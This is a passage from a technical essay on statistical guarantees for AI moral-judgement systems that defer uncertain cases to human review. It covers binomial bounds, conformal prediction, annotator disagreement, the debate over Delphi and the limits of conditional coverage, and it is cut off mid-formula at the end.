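| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Certifying a model takes many more kept cases when its true error rate is only a little below the target. With five mistakes, certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes about 1,050 kept cases, even though the observed error rate is then just under 0.5%.

These figures count only kept cases. If a model keeps one case in six and makes no mistakes on those, certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes about 1,800 labelled cases. For moral verdicts, each label may be the majority of several people's judgements, which further multiplies the number of judgements needed. A target of 5% or 10% is feasible for a modest annotation project, but 0.1% probably isn't unless the labels already exist.

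### Testing the guarantee against human majorities

Jung and colleagues found that the usual confidence scores greatly overstated how often a model's judgments matched human preferences. On a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4-turbo's own probabilities had an average calibration gap of 0.217. Asking the model to state its confidence in words did not reduce the gap.

The alternative, called simulated annotators, has the model imitate several people. Each simulated annotator is a prompt containing five examples of one real annotator's choices, and the model predicts what that person would choose in the new case. Each answer's probability is averaged over five such prompts, and the larger average is the confidence. If the simulated annotators disagree, the confidence falls.

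This reduced the gap for GPT-4-turbo on chatbot answers from 0.217 to 0.095, and raised the chance that a correct judgement received higher confidence than a wrong one from 0.642 to 0.723. But much of the improvement may not come from imitating people. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices in the prompts with random ones, the gap was still only 0.113 and that chance was still 0.705. The real choices mattered more on summaries of online posts, where the chance was 0.731 for the model's own probabilities, 0.734 with random choices and 0.755 with real ones.

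Jung and colleagues also used the summaries for their main test of the guarantee. They ran Mistral-7B, the cheapest model, first, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo. Each model judged the cases on which it was confident enough and passed on the rest, and the system abstained if GPT-4-turbo was also unsure. The target was 90% agreement with the human majority, with a failure probability of $\delta = 0.10$ split equally among the three models. They used 500 calibration cases and set each model's confidence threshold on those that the earlier models had passed on. They repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

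| Method | Cases kept | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, fixed 90% confidence threshold | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold fitted to the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models with the binomial bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. Choosing the threshold at which the observed error rate just meets the target failed in more than half of the runs. Using the binomial bound raised the success rate to the guaranteed 90%, and the system kept only two percentage points fewer cases. The cascade partly explains this, since more than half of the judgements came from the two cheaper models.

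Jung and colleagues also checked whether the system abstained on cases that people find debatable. They took 600 pairs of chatbot answers, collected three to five human judgements on each pair, and measured the share of people who sided with the majority. With a 90% target, this share averaged 81.5% when the system abstained and 90.2% when it didn't, a highly significant difference. Two superficial features, the relative length of the answers and the overlap in their wording, did not differ significantly between the groups.

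The deferred cases were more contested on average, but the two groups overlapped considerably. With five annotators, the majority share cannot fall below 60%, so the range is narrow. Even so, an average share of 81.5% among the deferred cases means that people largely agreed on many of them. The system also kept some contested cases. In one example from the paper, Mistral-7B chose between two summaries, and only 60% of the annotators agreed on which was better. The guarantee allows this because it limits how often the model departs from the majority, whatever the size of that majority.

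### Guarantees on average and guarantees with high probability

The binomial bound protects an operator against an unlucky calibration set. With $\delta = 0.10$, at most one calibration set in ten gives a threshold with selective risk above the target. A weaker guarantee, like the one for marginal coverage, limits only the average selective risk over calibration sets, which lets the model keep more cases.

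*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the average kind for the same task of judging pairs of answers. Models that judge pairs tend to favour an answer because of its position. To correct for this, the model judges each pair in both orders, and the confidence score is based on the average of the two probabilities. If the order changes the model's preference, the average moves towards one half and the model is more likely to defer the case.

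The calibration rule adds $-\alpha$ for each correct kept judgement and $1-\alpha$ for each wrong one, where $\alpha$ is the target error rate. It picks the most lenient threshold at which the total is $-1$ or lower. With a 10% target, a threshold that keeps 300 calibration cases passes with up to 29 errors. The binomial bound at 90% confidence would allow only about 22.

At a 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for all four models on all three main datasets. Because these averages are so close to the target, many individual splits probably exceeded it. At that target, the models kept from 24.6% of cases, for the weakest model on one dataset, to 98.3%, for a stronger model on another. At a 5% target on the harder dataset, the weakest model kept 1.8% of cases and the largest kept 7.2%.

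Badshah and colleagues also report that their score ranks errors better than simulated annotators, for example 0.777 against 0.600 for one model. But their version of simulated annotators counts votes among five prompts, so its score can take only three values. Jung and colleagues averaged probabilities, which gives a finer ranking, so the comparison probably understates how well their method performs.

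The theorem behind the budget rule has a more serious problem. It is supposed to keep the selective risk at or below $\alpha$ for any model and any score. Suppose a model is wrong on 12% of cases at every level of confidence. Its selective risk is then 12% at every threshold, so no threshold meets a 10% target. Yet the rule will accept one if the ten most confident calibration cases contain no errors, which happens in about 28% of calibration sets. The proof wrongly treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases even after those cases have helped to choose the threshold.

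### Why a stricter threshold can raise the error rate

The same step is harmless in ordinary conformal prediction, where a more cautious threshold can only add verdicts to a set, so it never increases misses. But a stricter threshold can raise selective risk. Suppose a model keeps 300 cases and gets 18 wrong, or 6%. A stricter threshold defers 100 of them, including only 2 of the errors. The model now keeps 200 cases and gets 16 wrong, or 8%. The number of errors fell, but the error rate rose because the number of kept cases fell by a larger proportion.

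Conformal risk control, a generalisation of conformal prediction, limits the average of any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. One such loss is the share of all cases that are both kept and wrong. With 999 calibration cases, an operator can hold this share to at most 3% on average by picking the most lenient threshold at which the model keeps no more than 29 errors. This may be the better target for someone who mainly cares about how many wrong verdicts reach the public, and the guarantee has a simple proof. The guarantee does not limit the selective risk, the error rate among kept cases, which could still be high if the model keeps few cases.

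*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to losses that can go up as well as down. The guarantee then depends on how much the loss on a case changes when that case is left out of the data used to set the threshold, which is called stability. If confidence ranks the cases well, removing one case barely moves the threshold and the correction is small. In the example with 12% errors everywhere, removing one case can move the threshold from keeping almost nothing to keeping hundreds of cases.

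In a test with 1,000 calibration photographs and a target of 90% accuracy, Angelopoulos estimated the correction at 0.006. Accuracy on the kept photographs was very slightly below 90% without the correction and slightly above with it. A method with a high-probability guarantee kept fewer photographs. The correction applies to the loss averaged over all cases, so the error rate among kept cases could exceed the target by up to 0.006 divided by the acceptance rate, or one percentage point if the model keeps 60%. Angelopoulos estimates the correction by resampling the calibration data and has no proof that the estimate is reliable, so the guarantee is approximate in practice.

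### Certifying risk, acceptance and cost together

A model can achieve a low selective risk by deferring nearly every case, so an operator may also want a guarantee on the acceptance rate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) jointly bounds, with high probability, the selective risk, the acceptance rate, and the value of the kept decisions minus a penalty for deferrals. The bounds hold simultaneously for every pair of thresholds on a list fixed in advance, so they remain valid when the operator picks the pair with the best guaranteed value.

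Selective risk is hard to bound at low acceptance rates because few calibration cases are left to estimate it from. In a standard bound that uses only the range of the loss, the margin of error grows in proportion to one over the minimum acceptance rate. Yu and Liu also use the observed variance, so their margin grows with the square root of one over that rate. At a minimum rate of 10%, the factor is about 3 instead of 10. This let them certify acceptance rates up to 22 percentage points higher than the standard bound did on one image-labelling task, but the standard bound did better on another.

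The binomial bound is exact when every error counts the same and there is only one threshold to choose, so a more general method adds little. But some moral errors may be worse than others. An operator who considers a wrongly approved act four times as bad as a wrongly condemned one could give them losses of 1 and 0.25. The binomial bound cannot handle unequal losses, whereas Yu and Liu's method accepts any bounded loss. If no pair of thresholds meets the requirements on both risk and acceptance, the method returns "infeasible", and the operator has to relax a requirement or collect more labelled cases.

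## What counts as the right answer when people disagree?

Conformal prediction and calibrated thresholds guarantee agreement with the reference label, whether that label is a majority vote, one annotator's opinion or a mistake. When people disagree about a case, the operator has to decide which of their verdicts to use as the label. That decision affects what the guarantee means and which cases the model defers.

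### Three possible reference labels

The usual choice is the majority verdict. It gives each case one label but discards the size of the majority, so a 51–49 split looks the same as unanimity. The verdict also comes from a small panel, whose majority can differ from that of the population. If 60% of people consider an act wrong, a random panel of three will call it acceptable about 35% of the time, and a panel of five about 32%.

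Another choice is the **verdict of a randomly drawn person**. A prediction set covers this verdict with a probability equal to the combined vote share of the verdicts in the set. Averaged over cases, this gives

$$\mathbb{P}(\tilde Y \in C(X)) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{y \in C(X)} \pi_y(X)\Big],$$

where $\tilde Y$ is the random person's verdict and $\pi_y(X)$ is the share of people who give verdict $y$ on case $X$. If majorities average 80% and every set holds only the majority verdict, the sets always cover the majority verdict but cover a random person's verdict only 80% of the time.

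The operator can also keep the **whole distribution of verdicts** and have the model predict it, for example 70% "wrong" and 30% "acceptable".

Suppose people split 95–5 on half of the cases and 65–35 on the other half, so the average majority is 80%. Suppose also that a model always picks the majority verdict and is less confident on the more contested half.

| Cases the model decides | Error rate against the majority | Error rate against a random person |
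|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0% | 20% |
| The clear half and one in five contested cases | 0% | 10% |
| Only the clear half | 0% | 5% |

If the operator wants an error rate of at most 10% against the majority verdict, the model can decide every case. To meet the same target against a random person's verdict, it has to defer 40% of cases. An error rate below 5% against a random person's verdict would be impossible, because one person in twenty dissents even on the clear cases. If the model's confidence did not differ between the clear half of the cases and the other half, the error rate would be about 20% at every threshold, which is above the 10% target.

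A random person's verdict is a sensible label when the model answers individuals, since the error rate then measures how often they would disagree with the answer. The majority verdict makes more sense when one rule has to apply to everyone, because a rule isn't mistaken just because a minority dissents. Using a random person's verdict also helps an operator who wants people to see the contested cases, because a 65–35 split counts as risky even if the model can reliably predict the majority verdict.

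### Calibrating on people's actual verdicts

*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) reports the effect of ignoring disagreement when identifying skin conditions from photographs, with 419 conditions to choose from. Several dermatologists ranked the conditions they found plausible in each case, and higher-ranked conditions received more weight. The "voted" label was the condition with the most weight overall.

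The coverage target was 73%, close to the 72.6% of cases in which the voted label was among the classifier's top three guesses. Prediction sets calibrated on voted labels contained the voted label about as often as intended, but on average they captured only 62% of the experts' weight. Some sets left out conditions that experts had listed, including melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues propose a correction called Monte Carlo conformal prediction, which calibrates on labels drawn at random from the experts' opinions. For moral verdicts, it would work as follows.

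1. Collect several people's verdicts on each of $n$ calibration cases and compute the vote shares.
2. For each case, draw $m$ verdicts at random with probabilities equal to the vote shares. On a 70–30 case, about seven draws in ten give the majority verdict.
3. Score each drawn verdict as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
4. Sort all $mn$ scores and take the one at rank $\lceil m(n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold. With 999 cases, ten draws per case and $\alpha = 0.10$, this is the 9,000th of 9,990 scores.
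5. Build prediction sets for new cases in the usual way.

With ten draws per case, this raised coverage of the experts' weight to the 73% target. The average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. With only two possible verdicts, larger sets would contain both verdicts more often, so more cases would be deferred.

The guarantee depends on the number of draws. With one draw per case, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction with a different label, so coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. With several draws, the calibration data contain repeated copies of each case, so the new case is no longer exchangeable with them. Stutz and colleagues treat each round of draws as a separate conformal predictor and average the p-values. This average can be at or below $\alpha$ with probability up to $2\alpha$, so they can prove coverage of only $1-2\alpha$, or 80% for a 90% target, though coverage stayed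 close to the target in their experiments. Extra draws are still useful because they make the threshold less sensitive to the randomness of the draws.

A further version restores almost the full guarantee by setting aside some calibration cases to measure how the averaged p-values behave, but it requires a safety margin. With 500 cases set aside and a 1% allowance for failure, the margin is about 7 percentage points, so an operator aiming for a 10% miss rate would have to set the procedure's target miss rate below 3%.

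The one-draw version is simpler and needs only one person's judgement per case. An operator who can pay for 3,000 judgements could collect one on each of 3,000 cases instead of three on each of 1,000. Coverage would then vary less between calibration sets. The spread would fall by about 40% if people always agreed, and by less if they often disagreed, because second and third judgements on a case would then add information too. But with only one verdict per case, the operator can't tell which cases are contested.

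### Confidence fitted to majority labels

Majority labels also distort a model's reported confidence. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, study temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

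If 70% of people call an act wrong, the majority label is "wrong", and a model fits that label best with confidence near 100%. Contested cases therefore lower the fitted temperature. Tao and colleagues show this in a small simulation in which annotators split 70–30 on one of three groups of cases. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration gap against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, so an operator who checked only those labels would have thought the correction had worked. But the gap against individual annotators' labels increased from 6.3% to 9.6%.

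They found the same problem in real data. One dataset has about 51 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. Another has 100 people's opinions, for each pair of sentences, on whether one follows from the other. The table gives one model's calibration gap on each dataset, measured against individual annotators' labels.

| Labels used to fit the temperature | Photographs | Sentence pairs |
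|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| All annotators' labels | 1.5% | 3.2% |
| One randomly drawn label per case | 1.5% | 2.8% |

A more flexible correction fitted to majority labels did slightly worse than temperature scaling, so the problem was the majority labels, not the correction method. One person's label per case was enough, as with Monte Carlo conformal prediction.

This correction matters most when deferral depends on a fixed confidence threshold or when a reviewer sees the model's confidence. If there are only two possible verdicts, it would not change which cases a conformal threshold defers, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

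### Predicting how people will split

Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, apply conformal prediction to the whole distribution of labels. Their method returns a credal set, a set of distributions that contains the true one with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When there are two possible verdicts, a distribution is the share of people who say "wrong", so the credal set can be a range of shares.

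The model must first learn to predict vote shares, as a model in the Scruples project did for anecdotes from an online forum. The nonconformity score can then be the distance between the predicted and the actual share, and the operator sets the threshold from calibration cases as usual. Suppose the threshold is 0.18. If the model predicts that 85% of people will say "wrong", the range runs from 67% to 100%, and the model can answer "wrong". If it predicts 60%, the range runs from 42% to 78%. That range includes 50%, so the majority view is uncertain and a person should decide. A more cautious operator could let the model answer only when the whole range is above 75%.

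With this score, every range has the same width unless it reaches 0% or 100%. Javanmardi and colleagues also describe a version in which the model predicts how likely each possible vote share is, which lets the width vary from case to case. This can separate two reasons for deferral that a single confidence score of 55% would not distinguish. A narrow range around 50% means people are split, while a wide range means the model's prediction of what people think is uncertain.

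The guarantee requires the true vote shares, but operators have only the votes of a panel. Suppose 80% of the population calls an act wrong and the model predicts exactly 80%. The range would have to run from 60% to 100% to contain the share of a five-person panel nine times in ten, and from 73% to 87% for a panel of a hundred. Moral datasets with a few annotators per case would therefore produce wide ranges even if the model were perfect.

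In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) turn a credal set back into a set of labels by taking the smallest set whose combined probability is at least $1-\delta$ under every distribution in the credal set. A random person's verdict then falls in the label set with probability at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$, which is 81% if $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10%.

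Their nonconformity score, which averages the model's scores for the labels weighted by the vote shares, is less suitable for moral verdicts. With two verdicts, this average changes steadily as the vote share moves from 0% to 100%, so every non-empty credal set includes unanimous support for the model's preferred verdict. Such a set can never show that people are evenly split, whereas one built from the distance score can.

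### When the same person gives different answers

People also disagree with themselves. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as years of life to be gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session with the patients and their features in a new order.

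On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features favoured different patients. They also changed their answers more often on comparisons that seemed to be close calls for them, judging by their other choices.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had found a similar pattern in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, a smaller study with up to ten sessions. Participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on comparisons that almost everyone agreed on, and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. They had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials, so accidental clicks probably explain little of the difference.

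This instability limits how well any model can match an individual. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, a model that always predicts that answer will be right 80% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing what made the person change. If the changes are independent, the person's own answers on two occasions will match only 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$). The real limit may be lower than the measured stability suggests, because Keswani and colleagues identify the usual answer from the same few responses they use to measure stability. Someone who flipped a coin on six showings would appear about 66% stable.

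The majority of a large panel should be steadier, since individual changes partly cancel out, though Boerstler and colleagues did not measure this. But if each person answers only once, an 80–20 vote could mean either that a fifth of people firmly disagree with the rest or that everyone gives the minority answer one time in five.

It is also unclear which answer should count when a person's answers change. If the changes are noise, the operator should use each person's usual answer as the label. If people are learning what they value, the latest answer is better, and earlier labels may be out of date.

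Keswani and colleagues found signs of both. About half of the participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or had worked out which features mattered to them. Another 153 people kept changing how much weight they gave each feature, which looks more like noise, although some of them may have been judging each comparison on its own terms. Models trained on individual participants' choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest group.

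Inattention alone doesn't explain the results well, because people who took longer to answer gave slightly less stable answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed their mind, and need to collect reasons too. An operator could ask people to reconsider their verdicts before using them as labels. The guarantee would then cover considered verdicts, which seem a better standard than first reactions but take more work to collect.

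### Errors that the labellers share

Annotators can also agree with each other and be wrong. Suppose that each case has a correct verdict $Y^*$, and that the reference label $Y$ differs from it in a share $\eta$ of cases. If a prediction set misses the correct verdict, then either the set also misses the reference label or the reference label is wrong. Therefore

$$\mathbb{P}(Y^* \notin C(X)) \le \mathbb{P}(Y \notin C(X)) + \mathbb{P}(Y \ne Y^*) \le \alpha + \eta,$$

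so coverage of the correct verdict is at least $1-\alpha-\eta$. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\eta = 0.05$, it is at least 85%.

The effect on selective risk can be much larger. A kept verdict is wrong only if it differs from the reference label or matches a reference label that is wrong. If a share $\eta$ of all cases have wrong labels, those cases could all be among the ones the model keeps. If the model keeps a share $a$ of cases and its selective risk against the reference label is $r$, its error rate against the correct verdict can be as high as $r + \eta/a$. For example, if 5% of all cases have wrong labels, a model that keeps 70% of cases with a selective risk of 3% could have an error rate of about 10%. If it kept only one case in six with the same selective risk, its error rate could be 33%.

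Shared prejudice could come close to this worst case. If almost everyone in the labelling pool shares it, the labels will be nearly unanimous, and the model will learn them with high confidence. It will then keep exactly the cases that someone from outside the pool should check, instead of deferring them. Careless labelling does less harm because the model may still give the correct verdict, in which case the bad label only raises its measured error rate.

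We cannot determine $\eta$ from the calibration data. Two worlds could have identical cases and labels, with every label correct in one and every label about a certain kind of act wrong in the other. Any calculation from the data would give the same result in both. Stutz and colleagues likewise note that, in diagnosis, nobody can guarantee coverage of true labels that nobody observes. Recruiting more annotators from the same population makes the majority verdict more stable but does not remove the prejudices they share.

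Labels from another community can at least show that some verdicts are wrong. If two groups' majority verdicts differ on 12% of cases, at least one group is wrong on each of those cases, so their error rates add up to at least 12%. The labels don't show which group is wrong, and both could be wrong on cases where they agree.

### The dispute over Delphi

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) criticise Delphi for treating the average opinion as the morally correct one. They compare it with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, where the average guess was close to the real weight and people could check it by weighing the ox. There is no similar check for a moral verdict. Their example of a shared error is prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe hold and a model trained on crowdsourced judgements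 could learn.

Talat and colleagues argue that ethics is a continuing public debate with no answer key. On that view, $\eta$ may not have a definite value, which is a more serious problem than a large $\eta$. Historical changes such as the abolition of slavery depended on people who rejected the common opinion of their time, and a model fitted to that opinion would have labeled their views wrong.

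They also object that Delphi's training data mix moral judgements with other kinds. For drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, Delphi outputs "it's bad", which is health advice. They worry about accountability too, because the crowdworkers judged other situations and never endorsed the new verdicts the model derives from their answers. They conclude that such a model is "unsafe at any accuracy".

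Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of people's moral judgements, not a guide to what is right. They follow an early proposal by the philosopher John Rawls to collect many people's judgements and look for the principles behind them. They argue that this is worthwhile whether or not objective moral truths exist, because patterns in these judgements could either lead towards those truths or give a consistent picture of what people believe. They accept that crowdworkers share prejudices, and think principles of justice should eventually constrain what a model learns from the crowd, as Rawls later proposed.

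Talat and colleagues reply that a moral verdict is a claim about how people should act, whatever its makers intended. "It's wrong" does not mean "most of these annotators would call it wrong".

The descriptive reading fits the statistical guarantee exactly, since coverage is a claim about which label the annotators would give. It fits a deferral system less well, because the system is meant to let some verdicts stand without review, and an operator who acts on one of those verdicts is treating the annotators' opinion as a decision. Deferral partly answers the objection about accountability, because a named person takes responsibility for each deferred case. But the annotators mostly agreed on the cases that are not deferred, and a prejudice they share would be hardest to notice in those cases.

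An operator who suspects a particular prejudice could require a person to review every case it might affect, however confident the model is. This rule follows the spirit of Rawls's later proposal. If the operator fixes the rule in advance and calibrates only on the remaining cases, the guarantee still holds for those cases. But the operator has to know which prejudices to look for, and can't learn this from the labels.

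### Judging more than the verdict

Some researchers argue that agreement on verdicts is too narrow a test. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) distinguish moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving them for morally appropriate reasons). They cite Haas and colleagues' warning that a model might imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

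Their own test uses no reference label. They check whether a model gives the same verdict when only the wording changes, whether its verdicts move consistently in one direction as the stakes rise, whether it avoids near-random choices, and whether it rejects an option when everyone involved prefers another permitted option. Always waiting for human input counts as a consistent choice, so the test doesn't penalise deferral.

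Libert and colleagues applied this test to nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a factory had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's approval. They wrote each scenario in five wordings at five levels of severity and ran each version 100 times. Rewording alone could shift the rate at which a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model was consistent across all three scenarios.

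These were deliberately hard dilemmas, so the models may be much steadier on routine cases. The result still matters for calibration, because a guarantee that covers new cases worded with the same variety as the calibration cases does not ensure that a user who rephrases a question will get the same verdict. An operator could put each case to the model in several wordings and defer it if the verdicts differ, as long as the calibration cases go through the same procedure.

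However, consistency doesn't show that a verdict is right, because a model could apply the same prejudice in every wording and at every level of severity. The test can expose a model that has no settled view, but it doesn't estimate $\eta$.

### When agreement is the right target

The criticism of agreement is weaker when an institution has the authority to settle the question. A platform decides what its own rules on abuse forbid, and a hospital's ethics committee may have the final say on which treatments the hospital offers. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. If the task is to predict the institution's verdict, that verdict is correct by definition, so $\eta$ is zero when the institution's decisions are the reference labels.

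Often the labels come from someone else, such as junior moderators applying the platform's rules. Their labels sometimes differ from the verdict the platform's senior panel would give, but the operator can measure how often. Suppose the panel reviews a random sample of 500 calibration cases and disagrees with the moderators on 20, or 4%. The operator can then be 95% confident that the overall disagreement rate $\eta$ is below about 5.8%. If the prediction sets cover the moderators' labels at least 90% of the time, they cover the panel's verdict at least about 84% of the time. This works because the panel can give the authoritative verdict on some cases, whereas nobody can look up the correct answer to a moral question.

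Authority over a decision does not make the decision morally right. A court can have the final say on what the law requires and still reach an unjust result, so the guarantee applies to the institution's verdict, not to whether that verdict is just. Authority is also limited in scope. A hospital committee can settle what its own staff should do, but not what a stranger should think about a family quarrel. Delphi's annotators had no authority over the people who typed in questions, so for a system like that, agreement with the annotators shows only what a particular group thought.

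## Does the guarantee hold for hard cases or only on average?

Marginal coverage is an average over all cases, so easy cases can make up for hard ones. Suppose 80% of cases are clear, and their prediction sets contain the reference label 95% of the time. The other 20% are contested, and their sets contain it only 70% of the time. Overall coverage is then

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90,$$

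which meets a 90% target exactly. If the model keeps 60% of the contested cases and no sets are empty, half of its verdicts on them are wrong. An operator who checked only the overall figure would see no problem.

Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, shows that with 90% overall coverage, at most 20% of cases can have coverage of 50% or less. If more did, the overall miss rate would exceed 10%. This bound needs no assumptions about the data, but it's weak. A tighter one depends on how much coverage varies from case to case. In the example above, the variance is 0.01, so at most 20% of cases can have coverage of 70% or less, which is exactly the share in the example.

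That variance is hard to estimate. Colombo estimated it from the misses among each case's nearest neighbours and got values between 0.007 and 0.015 on four datasets with a 95% target. But the number of neighbours was very small (eight for a sample of 5,000), so chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.006. Much of the measured variation may therefore be noise. Neither bound identifies which cases have low coverage.

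### Why no method can cover every case

An operator would prefer conditional coverage, which gives each individual case at least a 90% chance of getting a set that contains its reference label. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. The proof adapts a lemma from Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012).

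The idea is simple. Take a description that does not appear in the calibration set, and imagine two populations that agree about every other case. People in one population call this act acceptable, and people in the other call it wrong. Calibration sets from the two populations look the same, so a procedure has to treat the new case the same way in both. To keep its promise in the first population, it must include "acceptable" at least 90% of the time. To keep it in the second, it must include "wrong" at least 90% of the time. It therefore leaves out each verdict at most 10% of the time, and the set contains both at least 80% of the time. In general,

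$$\mathbb{P}(\text{both verdicts are in the set}) \ge 1 - 2\alpha,$$

where the probability is over draws of the calibration set. Vovk states the result for one verdict at a time, and the version for both follows by adding the two chances of exclusion.

With $\alpha = 0.10$, the model would defer at least 80% of cases and give the correct verdict on at most 10%, because giving a verdict means excluding the other one. A procedure could do about as well without using the descriptions, by returning only "acceptable" 10% of the time, only "wrong" 10% of the time, and both verdicts otherwise.

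A better model doesn't help. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that a procedure with this guarantee gives uninformative answers on every population where cases never recur, even those that are easy to predict. The guarantee has to hold even if similar acts get unrelated verdicts, but a model can generalise only if similar acts get similar verdicts. Lei and Wasserman's own method assumes some smoothness of this kind, and its coverage for individual cases approaches the target as the sample grows.

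The theorem covers cases that have no chance of recurring, but a written description can recur, so the bound needs a small correction. If a description makes up a share $p$ of all cases, the chance that it appears among $n$ calibration cases is at most $np$, so the set contains both verdicts with probability at least $1 - 2\alpha - 2np$. For 999 calibration cases and a description that makes up one query in a million, this lower bound is 79.8% instead of 80%. The result doesn't apply to a question that users ask all the time, because the operator can collect many people's verdicts on it and calibrate on those alone.

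### Covering every large group

A weaker goal is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least, say, 20% of cases, however someone defines the group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that an operator can already achieve this by raising the overall target to 98%. Misses are then at most 2% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one group that makes up 20% of cases, they are at most 10% of that group. If the smallest group has share $\delta$ and the allowed miss rate within each group is $\alpha$, the overall miss rate has to be set to $\alpha\delta$.

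Barber and colleagues also prove that, for numerical predictions, no method does essentially better than this blunt approach. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a proof for any kind of label, and one step of it helps explain why. If a method's guarantee holds for every large group of descriptions, it must also hold for every equally large collection of descriptions paired with their labels. One such collection is the model's mistakes, the cases where it disagrees with the reference label. If these make up 20% of cases, at least nine in ten of them must get a set that contains the reference label. With a threshold on probabilities, that means deferring at least nine-tenths of the mistakes. A model whose probabilities poorly separate its mistakes from its correct answers would have to defer most cases to do this.

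The solution is to protect fewer groups. Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for each group on a list and apply the most lenient of the thresholds for the groups a case belongs to. This works for any list, but a very rich list does no better than the blunt approach. For example, the list could contain every group of cases within some distance of a given case. They prove that such a list is too rich once each case has about twice as many numerical features as there are labelled cases. Language models often represent a text with a few thousand numbers, so 999 labelled cases could be too few.

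### Separate thresholds for groups and verdicts

If the operator picks a few groups that don't overlap, Mondrian conformal prediction can run the usual procedure separately in each one. A new medical case, for example, gets its threshold from the medical calibration cases alone. If all the cases are exchangeable, the cases within each group are too, so the usual guarantee holds for each group. The operator has to define the groups without looking at the calibration data.

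A guarantee for each group requires more labelled data, because the minimum calibration set size applies to each group separately. Every group needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ cases, which is 9 at $\alpha = 0.10$ and 19 at $\alpha = 0.05$. If a group has fewer, the model defers all of its cases. With only 9 cases, coverage would still vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Vovk suggests about 100 cases per group, or 2,000 labelled cases for 20 topics.

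Rare topics need not require much more labeling. If a topic accounts for 1% of cases, a random sample would need about 10,000 cases to include 100 on that topic. But the guarantee only requires exchangeability within each group, so the operator can pick 100 cases at random from that topic and label only those.

The operator can also set a separate threshold for each verdict. To decide whether "wrong" belongs in the set, the procedure compares the score for "wrong" only with the scores of calibration cases that people called wrong. This matters when one verdict is much more common than the others. If people call 90% of acts acceptable, a system that always answers "acceptable" has 90% coverage but misses every act that people call wrong. With separate thresholds, the set contains "wrong" for at least 90% of those acts.

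Vovk compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for genuine emails and spam, using 999 calibration messages and a 5% miscoverage level. With a single threshold, the prediction sets left out the correct label for 3.6% of genuine emails and 9.1% of spam, averaged over eight runs. With separate thresholds, the figures were 5.1% and 5.2%, and the share of sets with both labels rose only from 0.4% to 1.2%.

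The miscoverage level can differ between verdicts too. An operator who worries most about approving wrong acts could allow 2% misses on acts that people call wrong and 10% on acts they call acceptable. The 2% level requires at least 49 calibration cases labeled "wrong". With fewer, every set would include "wrong", so the model could never call an act acceptable without review.

### Groups that overlap

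Moral cases often belong to several groups at once. A question about a disabled child's treatment involves medicine, children and disability. Mondrian prediction would need a separate cell for each combination. Ten topics, five categories of people affected and four communities of labellers make 200 cells. At 100 labelled cases per cell, that would require 20,000 labelled cases.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, avoid this by making the threshold a sum of contributions, one for each group the case belongs to. For each candidate verdict, they fit these contributions to the calibration scores together with the new case's score under that verdict. The guarantee is exact in finite samples because the fit treats the new case like the calibration cases.

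They start from another way of writing conditional coverage. Covering every case at exactly $1-\alpha$ is the same as requiring

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha))\big] = 0$$

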